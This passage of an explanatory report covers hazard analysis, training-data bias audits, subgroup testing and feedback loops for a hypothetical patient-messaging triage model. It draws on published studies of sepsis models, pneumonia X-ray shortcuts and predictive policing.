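The team then has to ask the same questions about the new alert. A duty manager might be asleep or have learned to ignore alerts after a week of false ones.

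### Which method to choose, and what each costs

FMEA suits parts the team understands well, such as feeds, servers and suppliers. It is fairly quick, since the health line's dependency map has six links and listing three kinds of failure for each would produce 18 rows. It is weaker at finding harm that arises between parts. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* describes it as unable to detect complex system-wide failures.

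STPA is better for services in which people and software direct each other, and a team can start it before the design is settled. The work grows quickly, though. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. At that rate, the five control actions in the health line's control structure could yield 20 unsafe actions and 80 scenarios. STPA is also a worst-case method, so it doesn't estimate how often a scenario will happen.

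Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than older methods, but Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call it too slow for rapid software development. Both could be right, because aircraft makers compare STPA with other hazard analyses, while most software companies compare it with doing no hazard analysis.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats STPA and FMEA as complementary, which seems right for the health line. The team could use STPA on the route from patient to nurse, then FMEA on the components that the worst scenarios depend on.

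### Trials on machine-learning systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is the most relevant trial of STPA for the health line. It covers three systems: a Dutch tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. To prepare for the sepsis analysis, the researchers relied on a meeting with the tool's developers and a published paper. For the insulin project, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The lead author then carried out each analysis and checked the hazards with experts and against earlier research.

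The method can identify hazards in the sepsis tool that an audit of accuracy or fairness could miss. Even if the audit found nothing wrong, a doctor who trusted an alert too much, or misread it, could still misdiagnose a baby. The tool's role also depends on hospital policy. It gives advice if doctors may ignore its alerts, but it is in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to act on them. In all three cases, Rismani and colleagues also found scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use changed a system's capabilities faster than its safeguards changed. They turned their adaptations into a guide called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems).

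The trial shows that STPA can be applied to different kinds of AI and identifies plausible hazards, but not that it prevents harm. Rismani and colleagues both adapted the method and judged the results, and they did not compare the hazards they listed with later incidents. They acknowledge that PHASE takes expertise and time, that its results depend on the analysts' values, and that describing a system in terms of control and feedback works poorly where people make decisions together.

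*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* uses a narrower FMEA, which groups the causes of a wrong prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. The health line's blind spot for the second language does not fit well under any of these, since the hardware works, the model behaves consistently and the patients' messages are proper input. A team using these categories would need to add a fourth for the training data.

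### Using language models to draft the analysis

Much of the work in both methods is writing, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a picture of a control structure along with the losses and hazards, and asked it for unsafe actions and scenarios. They report high accuracy, whereas in two earlier studies they cite, about half or less of the output was correct. However, the test system came from the *STPA Handbook*, which may well have been in the model's training data. Checking whether the model's suggestions were correct also does not show how many hazards it missed.

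Hong and colleagues tried a similar approach on a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. But 50 hazards is at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and Hong and colleagues say the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Somebody still has to decide which hazards matter, and people may be tempted to skip this step once the document looks complete.

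Drafts can also look professional and still be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists the common faults: citations of safety standards that do not exist, rules too vague to test, and no record of which prompt produced which result. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up FMEA drafting but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

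Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to prevent some of this. For each pairing of a control action with a type of unsafe action, it creates an entry that the model must fill with either an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. It also withholds the final report while automatic checks show errors, unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. Stronger models helped. When the tool analysed its own design, a leading pair of models identified all eight safeguards that its makers had built around it, and a weaker pair identified three.

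### Can analysts find failures they have not imagined?

Hong and colleagues argue that when developers call a consequence unintended, they mean only that they did not anticipate it, though they may have been able to. This is a reply to sceptics of hazard analysis, who say that a team can list only the failures it can imagine and that the worst accidents are the ones nobody imagined.

Structured prompts help by replacing one large question with many small ones. Before San Francisco's power cut, an engineer asking what might go wrong for a Waymo car at a dark traffic light might never have thought of a citywide backlog of requests. An STPA analyst would have had to consider a remote worker's confirmation coming too late, and then explain why it might. A queue of requests is an obvious reason, and a power cut is a fairly obvious cause of a queue, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Thomas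 (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a similar structure for the scenarios themselves, to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers spot gaps.

Leveson and Thomas go further and call their four types of unsafe action "provably complete". The claim is reasonable for the ways an action can go wrong, but it does not guarantee that the team has drawn every controller or thought of every circumstance. If the health line's diagram leaves out the ambulance planners who use its daily count, no entry will prompt anyone to ask what happens when the count misleads them. Tetteh and colleagues' tool has the same limit, because the model draws the control structure freely before the compulsory entries begin.

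The best evidence that structured methods help analysts find more hazards would come from blind tests, in which analysts study a system without knowing that it has had an accident. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in some such tests only STPA found the cause, but they give no figures for how often it succeeded, and Leveson developed the method. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mention a blind comparison of several methods on a coolant injection system. Hong and colleagues say they found hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions, but they had no comparison team working without the method.

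A health service can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams look for them separately, much as Rismani and colleagues suggest. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, there are about 60, and the two teams have found 50 of them. They have probably missed more than ten, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, especially if they use the same language model.

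## Checking training data for bias

The health line's list of hazards includes urgent messages from one language group going unread more often than those from the other. The most likely cause is the model's training data, so the team's third check is to audit that data. The team asks where the examples came from, who is missing from them, what each label actually measures and which irrelevant clues predict it. Once the team has a model, it tests the model on each group of patients and at each new site.

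A company that rents its model from another company can audit only the training examples it adds itself, so it has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

### Where the examples came from

Datasets carry traces of how people collected them. Torralba and Efros (2011) demonstrated this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a simple program to tell which of 12 computer vision datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. The program was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Cropping the images to show only cars did not remove the traces, because one dataset had a disproportionate number of side views and another had a lot of racing cars.

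The traces affected accuracy. Programs trained to recognise pictures of cars averaged 53.4% on new pictures from the same collection, but 27.5% on pictures from the others. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including how each team selected images, photographers' habits and inconsistent labels. They also suspected unrepresentative examples of things that are not cars. The health line could have that problem if all its routine training messages were requests for appointments, since the model would never learn to tell a patient in an emergency from one who is worried but healthy.

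Researchers spent the next decade building larger and supposedly more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them, using a million training images from each. Their neural network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He split a single collection into three at random, the network did no better than chance on new images, so it must have relied on real differences between the original collections, most of which people can't easily see.

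*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces some of these differences to the collectors' choices. YFCC's images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr and tend to show outdoor scenes or people together. DataComp's creators kept web images that resembled those in ImageNet, an older collection, which may be why DataComp's images contain the fewest different objects. An audit should therefore record the filters as well as the sources. Filters can also miss harmful data, so a supplier's assurance that it filtered the data does not show that the data are clean.

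The health line's team can run the same test by training a program to tell the line's training messages from those in a small pilot. If the program does much better than chance, the messages it classifies most easily will show how the two sets differ.

### Who is missing

YFCC began with about 100 million photos and videos. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) reports that the collection is skewed towards the United States and that some users contributed far more than others. Developers later cut it to 15 million images, keeping those with a proper title or an English description, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). This was a reasonable way to discard images labelled only with file names or camera settings, but it probably also removed images from many people who don't write in English. The 2025 paper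 found that, for models that link pictures with text, pre-training data predict a model's bias.

Suppose the health line has 40,000 training messages, 4,000 of them in the second language, and only about 400 of those are urgent. If a few chronically ill patients wrote half of the urgent ones, the model would mostly learn how those few people write. The team should therefore count urgent cases and how many different patients wrote in, not just messages.

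Counting records cannot identify people who are missing from the data altogether, such as older patients who always phone. To find them, the team has to compare the data with an outside source, such as the register of everyone the service covers.

### What the labels measure

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "urgent" or "routine". Developers often use a label that is easy to obtain instead of one that directly measures what they care about, and the substitute may be more accurate for one group than for another.

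*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The study examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The program predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward the patients in the top 3%.

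Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system. The program used cost as a substitute for need, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

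To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model might not achieve as much, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict. In new models the researchers trained on the hospital's records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic illness.

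The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. This label reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, since the predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Tests of the health line could miss bias in the same way. Suppose its developers label a past message urgent if the patient went to an emergency department within a day. Of every 1,000 patients with urgent problems in each language group, 800 in the first group go but only 500 in the second, because more of the second group live far from a hospital. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% on a test that used them, but it would miss 20% of the first group's urgent problems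 and 50% of the second's.

Nurses could catch this by reading 500 random messages from each group and marking the urgent ones without seeing the labels. In the second group, they would find about 50 urgent messages, about 25 of them labeled "routine".

Experts can also disagree about the right label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. They also measured a prediction model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with the illness a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions,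 so a buyer can't compare two suppliers' AUCs without knowing how each defined the illness.

### Clues that have nothing to do with the illness

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* how a hospital's identity can become a shortcut. They trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both sources and from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

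| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model performed better on the two hospitals' X-rays combined than on either hospital's alone. This was because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could improve its result on the combined set by rating Mount Sinai's X-rays as more likely to show pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

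This shows that the pneumonia model could have used the shortcut, but not that it did. An experiment provides better evidence. The researchers chose the training X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or about ten times as common at one. The imbalance raised the model's score on X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

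The same fault appeared in models built to detect COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests that such cues could arise because very ill patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand, and because a hospital may keep one machine for its COVID-19 ward. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) still lists reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging.

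A team can look for shortcuts by predicting the label from details that should not matter. On the health line, these might be the clinic's code, the type of phone and the length of the message. If these details predict urgency well, the model can use them as shortcuts. Deleting the clinic's code may not be enough, because the wording of a message could reveal the clinic, as an X-ray reveals the hospital.

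A model can also use a patient's identity as a shortcut. The NIH's 112,120 X-rays came from 30,805 people, so a random split of the images would have put many of the same people in both the training and test sets. Zech and colleagues kept all the X-rays from each NIH or Mount Sinai patient in the same set. The health line should do the same with its messages, or the model may score well on the test by recognising patients it has already seen.

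### Equally accurate models can behave differently

Even a thorough audit of the data is not enough to predict how a model will behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in other ways.

Researchers trained five copies of BERT, a Google language model, and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models differed only in the random numbers used during training. They matched human judgements almost equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90.

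The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, so some relied on gender far more than others. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to rely on it.

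BERT is tiny by today's standards, and few organisations could afford to train a leading model five times to see whether the result still holds. But the health line retrains its own model every month, so it should repeat its group tests on the exact version it plans to release. It can also train several versions and, among those equally accurate overall, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

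### Testing each group

The team calculates the percentage of urgent messages the model catches in each group. The difficulty is usually that there are too few cases. Suppose the model catches 90% of the first group's urgent messages in a very large test, and 42 of 50, or 84%, of the second group's. The 95% confidence interval for the second group, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 71% to 92%. The model might therefore be equally good for both groups, or it might miss urgent messages from the second group at almost three times the rate.

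With 1,000 urgent messages and the same 84%, the interval would narrow to about 82% to 86%, and the team could be confident that the gap was real. Fifty messages would be enough to detect a gap as large as the health line's actual gap. If the model caught 30 of the 50, the interval would be 46% to 72%, well below 90%.

The 50 messages must all be urgent, and since one message in ten is urgent, the team would need about 500 from the group. The same problem appears in Dutta and colleagues' very large study. Under one definition of sepsis, their 198,494 visits included 4,520 cases among White patients but only 36 among patients recorded as multiracial or other. The interval for the model's AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 for White patients and 0.85 to 0.94 for the smaller group.

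Paired tests make better use of a small sample. In D'Amour and colleagues' sentences about doctors, for example, only one detail changes between versions. The health line could have translators put 500 urgent messages from the first language into the second, then count how many the model catches in each. Any difference must come from the language, not the patients' symptoms. Translators may write more formally than frightened patients do, so the team would still need real messages in the second language.

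### Testing at each new site

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It was in use at hundreds of American hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas the developer had reported about 0.8. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to the developer's labels, which defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

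An AUC is easy to misread. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research, describes the model as 63% effective. The same summary reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients, so only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

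*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the model have given AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. Michigan's result therefore did not show how well the model would do elsewhere.

Epic's second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records, is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the sites needed very different cut-offs to catch 60% of cases. One had to act on scores of 14 or more out of 100, and another on scores of 37 or more. If the site that needed 14 had used 37, it would have caught less than 60% of its cases. The tests also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the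 patients fell ill in the first hour without a blood count, when the developer considers the scores unreliable.

The researchers checked the results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which the model did disproportionately badly. But their definition of sepsis counted only patients who eventually received antibiotics and had samples sent for culture. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the patients they overlooked would not have counted as cases the model missed.

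For almost six months, Dutta and colleagues had their hospitals' computers calculate a score for every patient every 15 minutes and hid the scores from staff. When the health line launches at each new site, it could also run its model silently at first, with nurses checking a random sample of messages. Hiding the scores also keeps the model from influencing the decisions that will later become its labels.

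### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the fault. If a group is missing, the team needs new data. To add about 400 urgent messages in the second language, the nurses would have to read about 4,000 messages. They could do this in just over two hours using their spare capacity. Few remedies take so little work, but many teams never estimate how much work is needed. Drawing on several sources also helps. Liu and He found that an equal mix of six image collections gave the best average result across all six, without using more images in total. However, Zech and colleagues showed with X-rays that a mixture can create a shortcut if the outcome is much more common in one source.

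If the labels are wrong, the team should correct them before adding more data, because more examples with the same errors would only reinforce what the model has learned wrongly.

Reweighting makes each example from a scarce group count for more during training. It takes almost no extra resources and can help when the examples are accurate but too outnumbered to have much influence on the model. But it cannot add variety. If the team counts 400 urgent messages nine times each, the model still learns from only 400 messages, and any labelling errors among them also count nine times.

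A separate threshold is the quickest remedy because the team doesn't have to retrain the model, only flag messages in the second language at a lower score. Suppose this catches 90% of the second group's urgent messages instead of 60%, but also causes 25,000 false alarms a day.

| | First group | Second group, same threshold | Second group, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 90% | 60% | 90% |
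| Flagged messages that are urgent | 100% | 100% | 64% |

The nurses would receive 115,000 flagged messages a day, just under the 120,000 they can read. With so little spare time, they would need about 22 days instead of two and a half to clear the backlog from a three-hour failure of the model. Separate thresholds can also create legal trouble, since American courts may see a different threshold for each race as disparate treatment.

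### When fairness measures conflict

With the same threshold, flags are equally reliable in both languages, but the model misses more of the second group's emergencies. With a lower threshold for the second group, the model catches emergencies equally well in both groups, but more than a third of the second group's flags are false alarms, so nurses might start to take them less seriously. Equal catch rates and equally reliable flags are both reasonable definitions of fairness, but the service can't achieve both here. Better training data could remove this conflict, which arises only because the model is weaker in the second language.

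Better data cannot always remove disparities between groups. Suppose that 10% of one group's messages and 20% of another's are urgent, and that a model catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones in both groups. For every 1,000 messages from the first group, it flags 90 urgent and 45 routine ones, so 67% of its flags are right. For every 1,000 from the second, it flags 180 urgent and 40 routine ones, so 82% are right. The model's error rates are the same in both groups, but its flags are more reliable in the second. Unless a model is perfect, this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ.

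Obermeyer and colleagues dealt with the conflict by checking whether patients with the same score were equally ill, which was the measure closest to the program's purpose. For the health line, a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted minute of a nurse's time, so equal catch rates should come first as long as the nurses can keep up with the flags. The managers should choose the measure before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily pick whichever one the model passes.

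## Checking whether the system's decisions distort its future data

A dataset that passes every audit before launch can still become distorted afterwards, because the system's decisions affect which outcomes the service records. The fourth check is to work out, before the first retraining, how each decision could change later data.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops into five kinds according to what the decision changes. This table applies each kind to the health line and adds a question that would help to detect it.

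| Loop | What the decision changes | Example on the health line | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Patients who get no reply stop writing | Is any group's share of users falling? |
| Individual | The people themselves | A missed infection gets worse | Do people fare differently afterwards from similar people who got the other decision? |
| Feature | The information the system has about them | Each flag goes into a patient's history, which the model reads next time | Do any inputs record the system's own past decisions? |
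| Model | Which examples reach the training data | Only flagged messages get a nurse's verdict | Which outcomes does nobody observe? |
| Outcome | The result the system is trying to predict | Quick advice keeps a patient out of hospital, so the records show no emergency | Could acting on a prediction make it come true, or stop it coming true? |

One decision can start several loops at once. The sampling loop is especially easy to miss because the people it harms disappear from the data. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers give up, so the company's new recordings come mostly from native speakers. The next model may then be even worse for non-native speakers, while the average user's experience could keep improving.

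People may also change their behaviour on purpose. If patients learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply, some will use them to describe a sore throat, and the words will become a less reliable sign of urgency.

Feedback can also correct a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video recommender that at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate data on what people clicked, and the error faded over 50,000 steps. In another simulation, users left if they got no recommendation, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions and don't predict what a real platform would do, but they show why the team has to check what each decision changes.

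### When unread messages count as routine

The most serious feedback loop on the health line comes from selective labels, which are outcomes that a service records only for the cases its system acts on. The line's software worsens the problem by logging every unflagged message as routine, although nobody has read it. As a result, the logs show urgency rates of 9% and 6% for the two language groups, when the true rate is 10% in both.

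Suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's log. The new model flags 90% of the kinds of message recorded as urgent in the first group, 60% of those in the second group, and no others.

| Model | First group recorded as urgent | Second group recorded as urgent | Urgent messages missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 6% | 25,000 |
| After one retraining | 8.1% | 3.6% | 41,500 |
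| After two retrainings | 7.3% | 2.2% | 52,750 |

After two retrainings, the model catches only about one in five of the second group's urgent messages. Ordinary monitoring would not reveal the problem, because every flagged message is still urgent and each model still catches 90% of the first group's urgent messages and 60% of the second group's in the log it was trained on. The nurses' workload falls from 75,000 messages a day to about 47,000, which a manager might take as a sign that patients are getting healthier.

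The decline depends on the assumption that every new model misses the same percentages of what its log contains. A model that reproduced its log perfectly would flag the same messages as before, so the record would stay at 9% and 6%. A model might improve on its log by recognising that some "routine" messages closely resemble urgent ones. Continuing to train on the original data as well would probably slow the decline. In all these cases, the team still couldn't determine from the log alone how many emergencies it is missing.

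### Reading a random sample

The team should first leave unread messages out of the training data instead of logging them as routine. This removes false labels, but the only messages left are those the model flagged. All of them are urgent, so a model trained on them can't learn to recognise routine messages.

The nurses therefore need to read some unflagged messages chosen at random. The second group sends 500,000 messages a day, of which the model flags 30,000 and leaves 470,000. If the nurses read a random 1% of those, or 4,700, they will find about 200 urgent ones. Each of these represents about 100 unflagged urgent messages, so the model missed about 20,000. Adding the 30,000 it flagged gives a total of about 50,000, which brings the estimated urgency rate back to 10%.

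The estimate varies by chance, but it is easily precise enough to show that something is badly wrong. On 95% of days the nurses would find between about 173 and 227 urgent messages, giving an estimate of 17,300 to 22,700 missed.

The same weights work in retraining, where each sampled message counts 100 times and each flagged message once. The sample also makes the training data more varied by adding about 6,000 urgent messages a month of the kind the model misses.

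Reading 4,700 messages takes the nurses less than an hour. A similar sample from the first group adds 4,550, and the two together use about a fifth of the nurses' spare capacity. The team can find more missed emergencies with the same effort by sampling messages with high urgency scores more heavily. Suppose the tenth of the second group's unflagged messages with the highest urgency scores contains 12,000 of the 20,000 missed emergencies. If the nurses read 5% of that tenth and 0.5% of the rest, they will read slightly fewer messages in total but find about 640 emergencies instead of 200. Each message they read then gets a weight of 20 if it came from that tenth and 200 otherwise. Every message must still have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out emergencies that the model confidently scored as not urgent.

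Random checks on the health line are easy to defend, because nobody is worse off when a nurse reads an extra message. But the nurses should read the sampled messages as promptly as the flagged ones, because reading them a week later would produce equally good statistics but wouldn't help the patients.

The service also learns from the sample that about 19,800 more of the second group's emergencies go unread each day. It would be hard to justify collecting data for months while doing nothing about these emergencies. The managers could lower the threshold for the second language immediately and accept the false alarms.

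In other settings, the random check can hurt someone. To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a bank has to lend to some of them, and those who default will damage their credit records. Small loans would limit the harm. Random police patrols may expose residents to stops they would otherwise have avoided, and no court should detain people at random to improve its data. A reasonable rule is to randomise only by giving some people more care or more benefit of the doubt than the system would have given them.

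### Why equal districts can keep unequal records

Police forces use predictive policing software to decide where to patrol, based on past crime records. Patrols produce new records, so the same loop can arise. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls.

Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

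Suppose the districts have equal crime rates but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of new discoveries come from A. After one more discovered crime, the expected number of red balls is 6.6 out of 11, still 60%. The new records match the old ones, so no one could tell from them that the districts have equal crime rates.

The 60% is an average over many imaginary cities. In any one city, early luck also has a permanent effect, so A's share might settle at 45% or 80%. In about a quarter of cities, B would end up with most of the patrols. A longer initial record makes the original error more likely to persist. If the urn started with 600 red balls and 400 black, almost every city would stay close to 60%.

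A small real difference in crime between districts can lead to a much larger difference in patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer's chance of discovering a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, although its fair share would be about 52%. If the police kept every record, however, moving from an even split to 90% would take billions of recorded crimes. The shift is faster when the difference between districts is bigger. It is also faster when old records are discarded, because recent patrols then count for more. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, records expired at random and the police used only crimes they had discovered themselves. Within 1,000 days, nearly all the patrols were going to the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents, although its fair share was 56.7%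 when compared with the neighbourhood in second place.

The correction discards more records from the places that police visit more. When officers spend 60% of their days in A and the rest in B, the police keep 40% of the crimes discovered in A and 60% of those discovered in B. If officers discover a crime on 10% of their days in each district, then in 1,000 days they find about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, and the police keep about 24 from each.

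Weighting makes the same correction without discarding records. Dividing 60 by 0.6 and 40 by 0.4 gives 100 for both districts. Counting each of the health line's sampled messages 100 times follows the same principle, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. Weighting requires at least occasional visits to both districts, because it can't account for crimes in a district that nobody visits.

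The correction only filters the records that go into the software, so a police force can apply it without access to the software's inner workings. Ensign and colleagues tried it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial product. With the correction, PredPol's predictions varied around the correct shares but were still noisy.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers are. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest Oakland neighbourhood a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers record more offences in A for the same conduct, the filtered data will still overstate crime there.

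### Simulated patrols and real ones

Ensign and colleagues built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's method on Oakland's records of drug crime. Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug use really took place. As simulated police added the crimes they found to the record, the predictions moved far from those estimates, and officers kept returning to the same neighbourhoods.

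Evidence from real patrols seems to conflict with this. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which officers followed the software's predictions on some days and human analysts' predictions on others. They found no significant difference between the two sets of days in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group.

Both results can be right. The simulation shows that a runaway loop is possible when software learns from crimes that police discover themselves, as they do with most drug offences. It can't show how often this happens, since the researchers had to assume how patrols affect discoveries. The trial shows that replacing analysts with software did not detectably change the mix of people police arrested. But if the city's records were already biased, the analysts and the software could have shared that bias. The trial also dealt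 with burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the loop should have been weaker. And because days with analysts and days with software alternated in the same areas, their records mixed, so a separate loop had little chance to develop under the software.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. This is evidence of where the predictions pointed, but the original records could have produced the same pattern without any feedback. A better test would assign each district to a single method for a year or more, keep the districts' records separate and measure crime by surveying residents.

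### When retraining settles down

A team that retrains every month also needs to know whether the cycle will settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe retraining with this rule:

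θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ<sub>t</sub>)

Here θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the current model's parameters, and D(θ<sub>t</sub>) for the mix of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model. Z is one case from the mix, ℓ is the model's loss (the size of its error) on that case, and E is the average over all cases. The next model's parameters are the ones with the smallest average loss on this data, which the current model helped to produce. A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged.

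Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if ε < γ/β:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most they can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means that one set of parameters is clearly best.
- β (beta) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

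Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, the model may never settle. For example, a navigation app might predict that a bridge will be clear, which leads drivers to fill it. The retrained app then predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the bridge clears. The predictions keep alternating for as long as the company retrains the app.

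The condition is hard to check in practice. The health line can't easily measure ε before launch, and a large neural network's loss usually lacks the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by relating changes in the data to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and it also looks for stable models. The more strongly people react to a model, the less a team should probably count on retraining to correct its errors.

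A stable model may still be bad. Suppose the health line released a model that flagged nothing and logged every message as routine. Retraining on that log would produce the same model, with no recorded errors, while 100,000 urgent messages a day went unread.

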